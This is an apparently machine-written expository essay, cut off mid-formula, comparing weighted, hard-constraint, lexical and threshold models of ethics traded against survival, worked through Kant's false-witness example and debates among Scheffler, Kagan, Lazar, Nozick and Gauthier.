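# Modelling Ethics as a Constraint Traded Off against Survival, and the Objections to It

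## What it means to trade ethics against survival

An agent faces a conflict between ethics and survival when it can go on existing only by doing something wrong. Moral philosophers have long used such conflicts as test cases, and decision theorists have tried to model them mathematically. Some models give ethics a weight that enough danger can exceed, while others treat ethics as a limit on what the agent may do to stay alive. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can measure ethics against survival at all.

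### The witness case

Kant gives a much-discussed example in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He imagines a man who claims that his lust is irresistible, and asks whether the man would still give in if he were to be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows outside the house. Kant thinks he obviously would not. In a second case, the man's sovereign wants to destroy an honourable person under a plausible pretext, and orders the man to bear false witness against that person or face the same immediate execution. Kant writes that the man might not venture to say that he would overcome his love of life and refuse, but he must admit that he could. Kant concludes that the man learns of his own freedom through the moral law.

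Kant gives no numbers and makes the execution certain. To compare models, suppose instead that a witness who refuses to testify falsely has one chance in ten of living, because the ruler may lose his nerve. Let certain survival be worth 100 to the witness and death 0. If he testifies falsely, he lives but commits a wrong of size 60. If he refuses, he commits no wrong, and his chance of living is worth a tenth of 100, or 10. Multiplying each value by its probability in this way is the core of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. The figures are arbitrary, and each model uses them differently.

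The weighted model adds survival and ethics into one score, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Give survival a weight of 1 and ethics a weight of *w*. Testifying then scores 100 − 60*w*, refusing scores 10, and the witness testifies when

100 − 60*w* > 10, that is, when *w* < 1.5.

Since 100 stands for certain survival, one unit is one percentage point of the chance of living. The weight *w* is therefore an exchange rate between wrongdoing and survival. A witness with *w* = 1.5 would give up one and a half points of his chance of living to avoid one unit of wrong. If testifying is a wrong of 60 units and refusing leaves him a 10% chance of living, he is indifferent between the two, since 100 − 90 = 10. His choice also depends on the danger. With *w* = 1, testifying scores 40, so he testifies if refusing leaves him a 10% chance of living and refuses if it leaves him a 50% chance. With *w*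 = 2, testifying scores −20, so he refuses even if execution is certain. Even then, he has not ruled out doing wrong to survive. He would commit a wrong of 40 units if refusing left him a 10% chance of living, since 100 − 80 = 20, which is more than 10.

A hard constraint rules out options no matter how much the agent would gain by taking them. Testifying is never scored, so refusal is the only option left, even if the value of survival rises from 100 to a million. Survival still matters in choosing among the permitted options. If the witness could also flee the night before, wronging nobody, with a three in ten chance of living, he would flee.

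Under lexical priority, the option that does better on the first consideration wins, and the second only breaks ties. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, by first letter and then by second. Each option gets a pair of numbers, the first for wrongdoing and the second for survival: (−60, 100) for testifying, (0, 10) for refusing and (0, 30) for flight. Testifying loses on the first number, so its 100 for survival doesn't count. Refusal and flight tie on the first number, so the witness flees because flight has the higher survival number. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, applies the same structure to two moral requirements, giving the example that no number of mild headaches could justify taking an innocent life.

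The last of the four models is the threshold constraint, a rule that holds until the loss from keeping it passes a set level. By refusing to testify, the witness loses 90, the difference between 100 and 10. If the level is 200, he may not testify. Even certain execution would be a loss of only 100, so no danger to him alone could lift the rule. Suppose the ruler also threatens his two brothers, on the same odds, and each life counts for 100. The loss is now 270, and the rule no longer holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a moral theory of this kind, called threshold deontology. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, one may not torture an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand.

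### Which constraints can be traded

All four models can imply that the witness should refuse, which makes it easy to miss how differently they treat what he stands to lose. Someone who describes ethics as "a constraint that the agent trades off against survival" might mean the weighted model, in which some amount of survival offsets each unit of wrong. They might instead mean a threshold constraint, which holds against any loss below 200 and yields above it. They cannot mean a hard constraint, because an agent that keeps one does not trade it for anything.

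The word "constraint" causes some of the confusion because it covers two quite different positions. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use it for moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximize the good. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Other deontologists (philosophers who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good) think a constraint always matters but can be overridden, especially to avert a catastrophe. A weight is a natural model for the overridable kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* takes a rule against killing that only saving 1,000 or more lives can override, and represents it by making a killing 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. This sets an exchange rate between killing and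 letting die, but the Catholic prohibition, as McNaughton and Rawling report it, has no such rate.

In mathematical optimisation, a constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, while a penalty is a deduction from a solution's score that large enough gains elsewhere can outweigh. In these terms, the weighted model attaches a penalty to false testimony.

### When every option is wrong

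So far the hard constraint and lexical priority have given identical answers. They come apart when the witness has no innocent option. Suppose that he once gave the ruler his word to testify as instructed, and that breaking one's word is a wrong of size 20. If he refuses, he breaks a promise. If he testifies, he bears false witness. Hard constraints against both acts strike out both options and leave him nothing he may do. Lexical priority compares −60 with −20 and selects refusal, the lesser wrong, before survival counts for anything. (The weighted model also still gives an answer, but the weight at which the witness switches from testifying to refusing rises from 1.5 to 2.25, because refusal now carries a wrong of its own.)

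*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes a version of the lexical model in which an agent upholds its duties first and uses value to break ties. It counts the model's plausible guidance in cases where any choice would violate a duty as an advantage. It describes the duty component as "infinitely weightier" than the value component, but attaching an infinite penalty to each wrong gives a different model. Smith shows this with a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Each of three drugs would cure the disease but may itself kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should clearly give the third. But if a death counts as minus infinity, any positive chance of death also comes to minus infinity, so the drugs tie and the infinite-penalty model permits all three. It would likewise permit the promise-bound witness either to testify or to refuse. Keeping separate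 finite numbers for duty and value avoids the tie.

Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, distinguishes prohibition dilemmas, in which no feasible action is permissible, from obligation dilemmas, in which more than one action is obligatory. He argues that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. If he is right, a set of prohibitions that sometimes leaves an agent without a permissible act is less open to the charge of incoherence than a set of commands that requires two incompatible acts.

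A defender of hard constraints may deny that the witness is trapped. Kant held more generally that a conflict of duties is inconceivable. *Deontological Ethics* says reasons for this claim are hard to find, but describes one way to secure the result, by writing exceptions into the duties until they no longer conflict. An example from Plato, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, makes this approach plausible. One ought to repay debts, but Socrates points out that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. Perhaps a promise to lie in court lapses in the same way, or never bound the witness. Refusing to lie would then be innocent, and the hard constraint would still permit an option. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) accordingly reserves the term "genuine" for cases in which whatever one does is actually wrong,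 and excludes those in which one merely cannot find out what is right.

The difference affects how far one model can stand in for another. A ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, so a model that permits the best-ranked option always gives the agent something permissible to do. Consequentializing a moral theory means restating it as an instruction to bring about the best-ranked outcome. This faces an obstacle when the theory allows dilemmas, in which no option is permissible. *Why Impossible Options Are Better* (Talbot, 2020) addresses this problem.

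### Three questions about the witness

Whether the witness will testify, whether it would be rational for him to testify, and whether it would be morally permissible are three different questions. Discussions of a trade-off tend to confuse them, partly because the same formula can be used for all three.

When the formula is used to predict behaviour, an observer estimates the weight *w* from a person's choices. If a witness testifies when refusal leaves him one chance in ten of surviving, but would refuse at even odds, his *w* is somewhere between 0.83 and 1.5. That estimate doesn't show whether he acted well. Kant's man treats prediction and duty as separate questions, since he will not predict his own conduct but is sure what he ought to do. The witness's choices also don't show how he reasoned. In the original case, a man who weighed the wrong at *w* = 2 and a man who never considered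 testifying would both refuse, and nobody could tell them apart by what they did. *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* raises the general worry that a decision model may pick out the morally correct act and still leave open whether it captures the agent's motives and psychology.

On what Smith describes as the subjective interpretation of decision theory, the values and risk estimates belong to a particular agent, and the theory selects whatever is rational for that agent given its preferences. A witness who cares nothing for the accused has *w* = 0. He should testify, in this sense of "should", even if refusing would leave him a 99 per cent chance of living, because testifying raises it to 100. By the same standard, someone who sincerely believes that false testimony is never allowed should not testify out of fear, because he would be acting against his own commitments, whether or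 not they are correct.

Smith himself uses decision theory for moral guidance. The values must then be objective, the risks must fit the agent's evidence, and the theory selects the acts that the agent may permissibly choose. The witness no longer sets *w*, which now stands for how much the wrong really matters relative to his life. Morality may also permit him more choices than a single score allows. Many people think that someone in his place may either save himself by committing some lesser wrong or nobly decline to. Philosophers call this permission to favour or sacrifice one's own interests an agent-centred option. A rule that permits only the highest-scoring act can represent such an option only as an exact tie.

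### Common units and rankings

Subtracting 60*w* from 100 assumes that a wrong and a life can be expressed in the same units. Two things are commensurable if a single scale of units measures both, so that an exchange rate exists. They are comparable if one can rank them as better, worse or equal, with or without a common unit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, oatmeal and cereal are comparable but not commensurable if oatmeal is clearly better but nobody can say how much better.

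Ruth Chang writes in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that commensurable options are always comparable, because a common unit yields a ranking, but that comparable options need not be commensurable. She criticises philosophers who conclude from the lack of a common unit that nobody could compare the options or choose between them on their merits. She adds that a comparison is always made in some respect. Oatmeal might be better for one's health but worse in taste, so calling it "better" is incomplete without saying in which respect. Usage of these terms varies. Joseph Raz, for example, calls two options incommensurable only when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is close to what Chang means by incomparable.

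The four models require different kinds of measurement. A hard constraint requires only a way to tell which acts are false testimony, with no comparison between the wrong and the witness's life. Lexical priority requires a ranking of wrongs, so that 60 is worse than 20. It ranks every option overall but allows no exchange rate, since no amount of survival makes up for one unit of wrong. A threshold constraint requires someone to judge how large a loss must be to lift the rule, which is a comparison at a single point. The weighted model requires an exchange rate that holds everywhere, from a small lie under a slight threat to a judicial murder under sentence of death.

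## Ethics as one weighted consideration among others

People accept small risks of death for small gains. They drive across town for a better dinner, and some take dangerous jobs because the pay is higher. Suppose 10,000 roofers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year for an extra £500. Together they accept one expected death for £5 million, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. None of them would agree to certain death for £5 million. But if they valued staying alive infinitely, they would have turned the job down, because no wage could make up for even a tiny added chance of death.

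Duties to other people don't seem to have infinite value either. Seth Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, points out that many people drive at speed past others just to get some chocolate, knowing that they might badly hurt someone. Few regard such trips as wrong, so even a minor benefit seems able to outweigh a small enough chance of doing serious harm.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Strong Is This Obligation?* (2009) uses differences in the strength of obligations as evidence for consequentialism, the view that an act is right only if no alternative has better consequences. Breaking a promise to meet a friend is a minor matter if the friend will merely eat lunch alone, but a serious one if the friend needs a lift to hospital. The obligation to keep the promise grows with the harm that breaking it would do. This is called the argument from concomitant variation, after one of John Stuart Mill's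 methods for finding causes, which holds that two things are probably connected if one varies whenever the other does.

A defender of weights needs to show only that obligations come in degrees and that some amount of danger to oneself can excuse breaking them. It is the second claim that counts against lexical priority, which also ranks wrongs from small to large but lets no amount of survival make up for even the smallest. An icy road is a good reason to miss a promised lunch, but hardly a good reason to leave a friend bleeding. At least some duties therefore give way to survival long before death is certain.

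Another argument for giving ethics a single weight is consistency. Suppose a man gives up five percentage points of his chance of living on Monday to avoid one unit of wrong, and on Tuesday commits one unit of wrong to gain one point. Had he done the reverse on each day, he would have committed the same amount of wrong and been about four points safer. Only someone who always trades at the same rate can be sure of avoiding this waste. The argument assumes that avoiding Monday's wrong can make up for committing Tuesday's. A deontologist will deny this if the victims are different people, but anyone who accepts it has a good reason to adopt a single weight.

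### Models that add a moral term

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, add a moral term to a wealth term. They wanted to explain why generosity in economists' experiments may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. In their model a person chooses the action that maximises

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

Here *a* is the action, *v* the stakes, *n* the strength of the social norm against the action and *s* the amount of scrutiny. *W* is the effect on the person's wealth, and *M* is the moral gain or loss the person feels. *M* becomes more negative as the action does more financial damage to others, the norm against it gets stronger and more people watch. The model explains why a traveller who will never return to a restaurant still leaves a tip, because the moral gain offsets the lost money.

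To apply the model to the witness, let *W* be the value of staying alive. The formula has no separate weight because *M* already includes it. For false testimony, *M* is −60*w*. Levitt and List typically expect wealth to matter more relative to fairness as the stakes rise, but they allow for exceptions, partly because higher stakes can also make an action worse. For example, people condemn embezzling millions more than shoplifting. The witness's danger has no such effect on *M*. If the ruler threatens him with execution instead of prison, the witness has more to lose, but the accused loses the same amount as before. Enough danger will therefore make the witness testify falsely, unless the size of *M* exceeds the value he places on his life.

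Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences natural selection would favour when people cannot see one another's motives. They consider two people who each choose a strategy. Write *x* for the agent's own strategy, *y* for the other person's, and π(x, y) for the payoff from playing *x* against *y*. The agent maximises

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first term contains the payoff the agent actually gets. The second contains the payoff the agent would get if the other person did the same thing, which is a version of Kant's test of acting only on a rule one could want everyone to follow. The weight κ, the degree of morality, runs from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for a purely Kantian one. Both terms use the same payoff function π, so they are in the same units.

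Suppose the ruler holds two witnesses in separate cells and orders each to testify against the other. If both refuse, each has a 50% chance of living, and if both testify, each has a 30% chance. If only one testifies, he has a 70% chance and the other has a 20% chance. (These are Alger and Weibull's payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma, multiplied by ten.) A selfish witness testifies whatever the other does. If a witness with κ = 0.5 expects the other to testify, he scores testifying at 30 and refusing at 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35, so he refuses.

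Such a witness's preferences can survive natural selection if people often deal with others who share their values. In this model π measures evolutionary fitness, so "survival" means that a type of preference persists in a lineage, though the individual may well die. Imagine a population in which everyone testifies and gets 30, except for a rare type that always refuses. If people met at random, a refuser would nearly always face someone who testifies and get 20, and the type would die out. But people often deal with relatives, neighbours and others who share their values. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which for a rare type is the probability of meeting another of the same type. Among full siblings who each take their preferences from one parent at random, σ is 0.5. A refuser then averages 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35, which is more than 30, so refusers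 spread.

This is the same sum that the witness with κ = 0.5 used to score refusal. In general, a rare newcomer who plays *x* among residents who play *y* earns (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x), which is the moral agent's formula with σ in place of κ. Residents whose κ equals σ already play the strategy that maximises this quantity, so a newcomer can at best match them. Such residents do not always cooperate fully. By the formula in Alger and Weibull's 2012 working paper, a stable population with the witnesses' payoffs always testifies when σ is at most a quarter, refuses two times in three when σ is 0.5, and always refuses when σ is at least two thirds.

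The model explains how a moral weight could evolve, but it applies only where people's payoffs depend on one another's strategies. Someone facing danger alone would behave the same way at every value of κ. The model also does not cover the original witness, because the accused has no comparable choice to make. The value of κ that natural selection favours need not be the value an agent ought to have.

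### Scheffler's multiplier and Kagan's objection

Those two models start from what an agent wants and add morality. Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), instead starts with the demand to bring about the best overall outcome and gives agents some freedom to favour themselves. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, calls the result a morality of personal concerns, because an agent may care more about another person's good than about their own.

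Scheffler lets agents count their own interests *M* times as heavily as anyone else's. (His *M* has nothing to do with Levitt and List's moral term.) An agent may choose an act P unless some alternative A would be better overall and

loss to others from choosing P over A > M × loss to the agent from choosing A over P.

Suppose each person's life counts for 100, and you can save five strangers only by dying. The strangers lose 500 if you save yourself, while you lose 100 if you save them. You may therefore save yourself if *M* is at least 5.

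Shelly Kagan objects that the same multiplier would allow you to kill. Suppose that you will die unless you kill five strangers, perhaps because you need something that is keeping them alive. They lose 500 if you kill them, and you lose 100 if you don't. These are the same numbers as before, so with *M* = 5 you may kill all five. The rule gives the witness even more latitude. The accused loses 100 if the witness testifies falsely, while the witness loses 90 if he refuses, because he would still have one chance in ten of living. With *M* = 5 he may testify as long as the accused loses no more than 450. The rule forbids him to testify only if *M* is below about 1.11, and at that level he would have to give his life to save two strangers.

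Smaller sacrifices make the problem worse. Suppose a stranger's death counts as a loss of 100 units and losing your savings counts as a loss of 1. If you may keep your savings even though they could save a stranger's life, *M*, the multiplier on your own interests, must be at least 100. You may then also kill a stranger to gain the same amount of money. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan separates the complaint that consequentialism demands too much of the agent from the complaint that it allows the agent to impose too much on others, though people often conflate the two. A multiplier addresses the first complaint by letting the agent impose even more on others.

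Scheffler later considered limiting the permission so that it covers refusing to make a sacrifice but not harming people in pursuit of a worse outcome. The witness could then decline to die for five strangers but could not testify. This works, but the multiplier no longer explains why the two cases differ. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) offers the explanation that an entitlement not to sacrifice oneself for the best outcome would be worth little if others could force the sacrifice. On this view, the reason for letting the witness protect his own life is also a reason to forbid him to take the accused's.

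Another reply still uses only weights but counts killing more heavily than letting die. Suppose a death you cause counts ten times as much as a death you fail to prevent, and keep *M* = 5. If you let five strangers die, the total against you is still 500, which your own life just offsets. If you kill one stranger, the total is 1,000, so you may not do it. Kagan's objection therefore defeats a model with one multiplier and no other moral weights, but not models with more weights. Whether such a weight captures everything a constraint does is a separate question.

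The fixed ratio is also a problem in cases that don't involve killing. If *M* is 100, which lets you keep your savings, you may also save yourself instead of 100 strangers. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) keeps Scheffler's general approach but drops the assumption that moral reasons must grow in proportion to values and costs. Such a theory could use one ratio for small sacrifices and another for the sacrifice of a life.

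### Whether the terms can be added

Levitt and List say explicitly that they are considering the case in which the moral and wealth terms are additively separable. Suppose an agent's overall score is V(e, s), where *e* is the agent's ethical conduct and *s* is how much survival the agent secures. The score is a sum of an ethical term and a survival term only if a given change in conduct makes the same difference at every level of survival:

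V(e, s) − V(e′, s) = V(e, s′) − V(e′, s′).

Here *e* and *e′* are any two kinds of conduct, and *s* and *s′* are any two levels of survival.

The condition is easy to break. Imagine a man who thinks that false testimony would spoil 60% of whatever life he had left. If he has a full life ahead of him, worth 100, the lie reduces it to 40, a loss of 60. If he is terminally ill and his remaining life is worth 10, the lie costs him only 6. His score is a product, so no fixed penalty for lying can represent it. An observer who saw him rank only certain outcomes could miss this, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum without changing the order. The difference would show up in his choices between gambles. (Taken literally, his view also implies that a lie costs him nothing if he is about to die anyway, which is hard to believe.)

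In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Kagan argued that moral philosophers unknowingly assume additivity, the view that each feature of an act adds a fixed amount to its overall moral status. They compare two cases that differ in only one respect, such as whether the agent kills someone or lets them die. If the cases seem to differ morally, they conclude that this feature matters by the same amount in every case. That conclusion follows only if additivity is true, and self-defence suggests that it is false. Killing normally seems much worse than letting die, but if someone is trying to murder you, it seems to matter little whether you kill him or fail to rescue him.

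Additivity may well fail when ethics and survival conflict. Lying in court to escape a small fine seems worse than telling the same lie to escape execution. If the danger makes the lie itself less wrong, the moral term depends on the survival term, and a fixed *w* will get some cases wrong.

One reply is that danger reduces the blame for an act without making the act less wrong. In *Accommodating Options*, Lazar discusses *Dudley and Stephens*, the English case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy to stay alive. They were convicted of murder but served only six months. Lazar thinks they clearly did wrong, but that their desperate situation largely excused them. A modeller who accepts this can keep the moral term fixed and treat blame separately.

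That reply doesn't help with self-defence, where danger seems to make killing permissible and not merely excusable. A modeller can instead let the size of the moral term depend on the whole situation, as Levitt and List do when they include stakes, norms and scrutiny in *M*. But this makes the model harder to test, because a modeller who can reset the moral term for every situation can fit almost any behaviour. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues more generally that weighing reasons requires only that they be roughly comparable, and is compatible with some reasons cancelling or strengthening others. If he is right, Kagan's argument rules out fixed weights but not weighing itself.

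### Permission to save oneself or others

Suppose Anna can save her own life or the lives of two strangers, but not both. Most people think she may do either. Most still think so if she could save a third stranger along with the other two. If one must choose the highest-scoring option, no single score can give both answers, however it weights Anna's survival against the strangers' lives. For both options to be permissible in the first case, they must have equal scores. If saving three strangers scores higher than saving two, it must also score higher than Anna saving herself, so in the second case she would have to die.

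Scheffler's rule avoids this because it does not require agents to maximise a single score. With *M* = 5, Anna may save herself whether the strangers lose 200 or 300, and she may also save them, because that is the better outcome. But as Lazar notes in *Accommodating Options*, Scheffler does not address whether agents may sacrifice themselves when that is not the best thing to do. For example, Anna might want to die for a single stranger who has slightly less to live for than she does.

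Another way to keep a single score is to permit any option that scores above a certain level. Lazar examines a version that Jason Rogers proposed in 2010, which adds conditions to stop agents from making things worse or passing up appreciable gains they could achieve with little sacrifice. The rule still fails when no option reaches the level, because it then requires the agent to choose the highest-scoring option. In that case, Anna would have to die to save one person who would be only one unit better off than she would. Lazar also objects that the rule gives no basis for setting the level.

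Kagan had identified a general difficulty behind such cases while reviewing a book by David Heyd and lectures by Thomas Nagel. Heyd claims that an agent's reasons to pursue her own ends and her reasons to promote human welfare cannot be compared in strength. This explains why Anna is free to choose, but it implies that she never has to help anyone, even when she would sacrifice almost nothing. Nagel lets personal reasons outweigh impartial ones. This explains why Anna may save herself, but not why she may die for the strangers instead, since she would then be acting against her stronger reasons. Kagan doubted that a coherent account of reasons could avoid both problems.

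### Justifying and requiring strength

Joshua Gert answers that a reason has two kinds of strength. Its justifying strength is its power to make permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong or irrational. Its requiring strength is its power to make it wrong or irrational not to act. A reason may have much more of one than of the other.

This allows Anna both of her choices. Suppose her own survival has a justifying strength of 500 and no requiring strength, and each stranger's life has a requiring strength of 100. An act is wrong if the requiring reasons against it outweigh the reasons in its favour. Anna may save herself, because the requiring reasons against it total only 200, or 300 with the third stranger. She may also save the strangers, because her own survival has no requiring strength. If there were six strangers, the reasons against saving herself would total 600, and she would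 have to save them. Because her reasons are all on one scale, she can have duties to help, but she is still free to choose between herself and three strangers. This avoids both problems that Kagan found in Heyd and Nagel. If not killing an innocent person has a requiring strength of 1,000, she may not kill one to stay alive.

Gert introduced the distinction for rationality, and Lazar applies it to morality in *Duty and Doubt*. He defends it with three judgements about runaway trolleys. He may divert a trolley from ten people onto a track where it will kill two. If one trolley is heading for his son and another for ten strangers, and he can divert only one, he may save his son. But he may not save his son by diverting a trolley towards two other people. These judgements conflict on a single scale. If saving ten people matters more than not killing two, and saving his son matters at least as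 much as saving ten, then saving his son should also matter more than not killing two. The conflict disappears if the strength to justify an act is separate from the strength to require one. Saving ten people can then justify killing two without being able to require him to let his son die, although the duty not to kill two people can require that.

Douglas Portmore gets a similar result with two rankings of outcomes instead of two kinds of reason-strength. In *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation* (2003), he argues that an agent may either protect or sacrifice her own interests whenever protecting them is morally worse but better all things considered. His later version forbids an act only if some alternative is better both morally and all things considered. Suppose Anna can save either herself or three strangers. Her own life counts for nothing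 morally and 500 all things considered, while each stranger's life counts for 100 on both rankings. Saving the strangers is better morally, by 300 to 0, but worse all things considered, by 300 to 500. Neither act is better on both rankings, so she may choose either.

Portmore's rule depends on giving an agent's own interests no weight in the moral ranking, which Lazar attacks in *Accommodating Options*. Suppose that Anna can survive only by killing a man who is culpably trying to murder her. If her survival counts for nothing morally, it cannot help make killing him morally better than dying, and she is merely permitted to act selfishly. Lazar thinks this gets self-defence wrong, because the innocent defender's life is part of what justifies the killing. But if her survival does make killing him morally better, killing him is better on both rankings, and Portmore's rule would forbid her to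 let herself die.

Lazar's own rule does not require that zero. An act is permissible if every morally better alternative would demand an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent. It is also permissible if the agent's own sacrifice is the only thing that makes it worse than the alternatives that do not demand too much. Anna may save herself from the trolley, because dying is too great a sacrifice to demand for saving three people. She may kill her attacker, because her life counts morally and killing him is the better act. She may also let him kill her, because only her own death makes that the worse choice. *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options* (Lazar 2020) defends these permissions by arguing that people own their interests, and so have a say in whether those interests count for or against an act.

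The rule doesn't excuse people from every sacrifice. Lazar imagines someone outside a burning building with ten people inside. She can save one person through door A without harm to herself, four through door B with moderate bruising, or all ten through door C with third-degree burns over her whole body. On Lazar's assumptions about which sacrifices are reasonable, she must go through at least door B, while door C is heroic but optional. B counts as the minimum under the rule only after someone has judged that saving three more people is worth the bruises and that saving a further six is not worth the burns. Lazar leaves that judgement to a fuller moral theory, so his rule still needs an exchange rate between moral gains and personal sacrifices, though the rate can vary between cases.

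## Ethics as a hard constraint

A hard constraint needs no exchange rate between wrongdoing and survival, but it needs a defence, because an agent who keeps it may lose everything. Some philosophers argue that respect for other people rules out using them, so the witness may not save his own life by sacrificing someone else's. Others argue from mutual advantage. People who can trust one another to keep certain rules do better than people who can't, which gives even a selfish person a reason to keep them. In ordinary life both arguments support much the same rules against killing, lying and cheating, but they lead to different conclusions when keeping a rule would mean dying.

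### Rights as limits on action

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguishes two ways of taking rights seriously. One is to treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimise the total number of violations. The other is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with a murderer, W, who is about to kill three people. A can stop him only by killing B, who is innocent. If the goal is to minimise killings, A should kill B. If B's right is a side constraint, A may not kill him, even though W will then violate the same constraint three times.

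Nozick bases his argument for side constraints on the fact that people live separate lives. A person may sensibly put up with pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because he benefits from his own sacrifice. Nozick argues that this reasoning doesn't justify making one member of a society suffer so that others gain more, because society is not a further person who benefits from the sacrifice. One individual loses and other individuals gain. Using someone in this way, he says, ignores the fact that "his is the only life he has".

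As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, need not believe in any such social person. She can say that losses are worth minimising whoever bears them, and that the dentist's is a case in which one person bears them all. To block this, Nozick has to hold that losses and gains add up within a life but not across lives. Even then, if no gain to others can outweigh B's loss, it follows only that B has no duty to sacrifice himself. Nozick needs a further argument to show that anyone who imposes the loss on B wrongs him, and the encyclopedia finds the one he gives suggestive but not compelling.

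The witness too has only one life, and on Nozick's view nothing the accused stands to gain can outweigh it. If lives can't be weighed against each other at all, the separateness of persons gives the witness no reason to put the accused's life before his own. The claim about imposing losses does give him a reason, because testifying would use the accused's life to save his own, while refusing uses nobody and leaves the ruler as the one who wrongs him. The constraint therefore implies nothing about whose life is worth more, and would be just as strict if the accused had a week to live and the witness fifty years.

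It is less clear that the constraint should be absolute. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), objects that Nozick moves from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons might make it considerably worse to impose a loss than to let one happen, without ruling out every imposed loss. That would justify giving killing extra weight, which a weighted model can already do. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick*, Nozick holds that anyone who rejects his conception of rights must either reject morality altogether or deny that each person is unique. Arneson's objection suggests a third possibility, that uniqueness matters a great deal but can be outweighed.

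Nozick doesn't always treat rights as hard constraints. He leaves open whether people may violate them to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror". In his chapter on risk and compensation, he also lets people cross some of one another's boundaries without consent if they compensate for the loss. The witness could then take a stranger's horse to escape, provided he paid for it later, but he still could not testify, because nobody can compensate a dead man. Yet Nozick writes in the same book that a system of paid crossings "embodies the use of persons as means", so the witness would still be using the stranger even if he paid for the horse.

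### What Kant's witness knows

Nozick borrows from Kant the idea that people are ends in themselves and not merely means. Kant himself uses the witness case to explain how a person can know that danger cannot outweigh a moral requirement. In the first half of the example, a man restrains his lust because he would be hanged for indulging it. This shows only that a strong desire gives way to a stronger one, which a weighted model can describe. In the second half the threat is the same, but the man now has a duty to refuse to give false testimony, and he admits that he could. Since love of life was his strongest desire in the first half, Kant infers that whatever could make him refuse is not another desire of the same kind.

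Kant thinks that the man could not know he is free without the moral law. People have no direct awareness of their freedom, and they experience only events that follow from earlier ones. But they are aware of the moral law, as something "not to be outweighed by any sensible conditions". The man judges that he can refuse because he is conscious that he ought to. Konstantinos Sargentis argues that this principle, "you can because you ought", is separate from the more familiar "ought implies can", though commentators often treat the two as one.

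The difference matters because a frightened witness who accepts only that ought implies can may reason that terror makes it impossible for him to refuse, so he has no duty to. Kant rules this out by starting from the witness's awareness of the duty, which he calls a fact of reason, meaning that people cannot derive it from anything they knew before. A sceptic can reject this starting point, and Kant has no further argument to make him accept it.

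The case is also weaker against the weighted model than it looks. A witness with *w* = 2 refuses even certain execution, so the model already allows that a man could refuse. Kant needs the stronger claim that no danger would justify false testimony. He comes closest to supporting it with the example of an acquaintance who admits to having borne false witness. The man defends himself by citing his duty to pursue his own happiness, the advantages he gained and the care he took to avoid detection. Kant expects you to laugh in his face or recoil in disgust. You would not reply that he had overestimated the advantages, because advantages are the wrong kind of defence. But this man lied for gain, and if he had lied to escape the gallows, many people would feel pity before disgust. The example is therefore poor evidence about survival.

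In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant holds that people owe everyone truthfulness in statements they cannot avoid making, "however great the disadvantage" to themselves or others. He concedes that a lie does not wrong a person who unjustly forces someone to speak, but he argues that it wrongs people in general because lies weaken the trust on which contracts depend. By this reasoning, the witness who gives false testimony extorted by a ruler would wrong everyone who relies on testimony, but not the ruler.

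### Constraints that pay

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive constraints without assuming that people care about one another. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that a rational person will become a constrained maximiser, someone who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others of the same disposition even when cheating would benefit them more. A straightforward maximiser would cheat in those cases. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes the project as an attempt to justify voluntary compliance with morality from instrumental rationality alone, meaning the effective pursuit of whatever one wants.

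In the earlier example, a ruler orders two witnesses to testify against each other. Each has a 50% chance of living if both refuse and 30% if both testify. If only one testifies, he has a 70% chance and the other has 20%. Even if they agree beforehand to refuse, a straightforward maximiser will break the agreement, because testifying improves his own chance whatever the other does. Anyone who recognises him as a straightforward maximiser will testify too, leaving each with a 30% chance. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other will both refuse, and each will have a 50% chance.

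Recognition is uncertain. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not infallibly. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser trusts a straightforward one, who takes advantage of it. In all other meetings both testify. Their average chances of living, in percentage points, are

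constrained maximiser: 30 + 20*rp* − 10(1 − *r*)*q*

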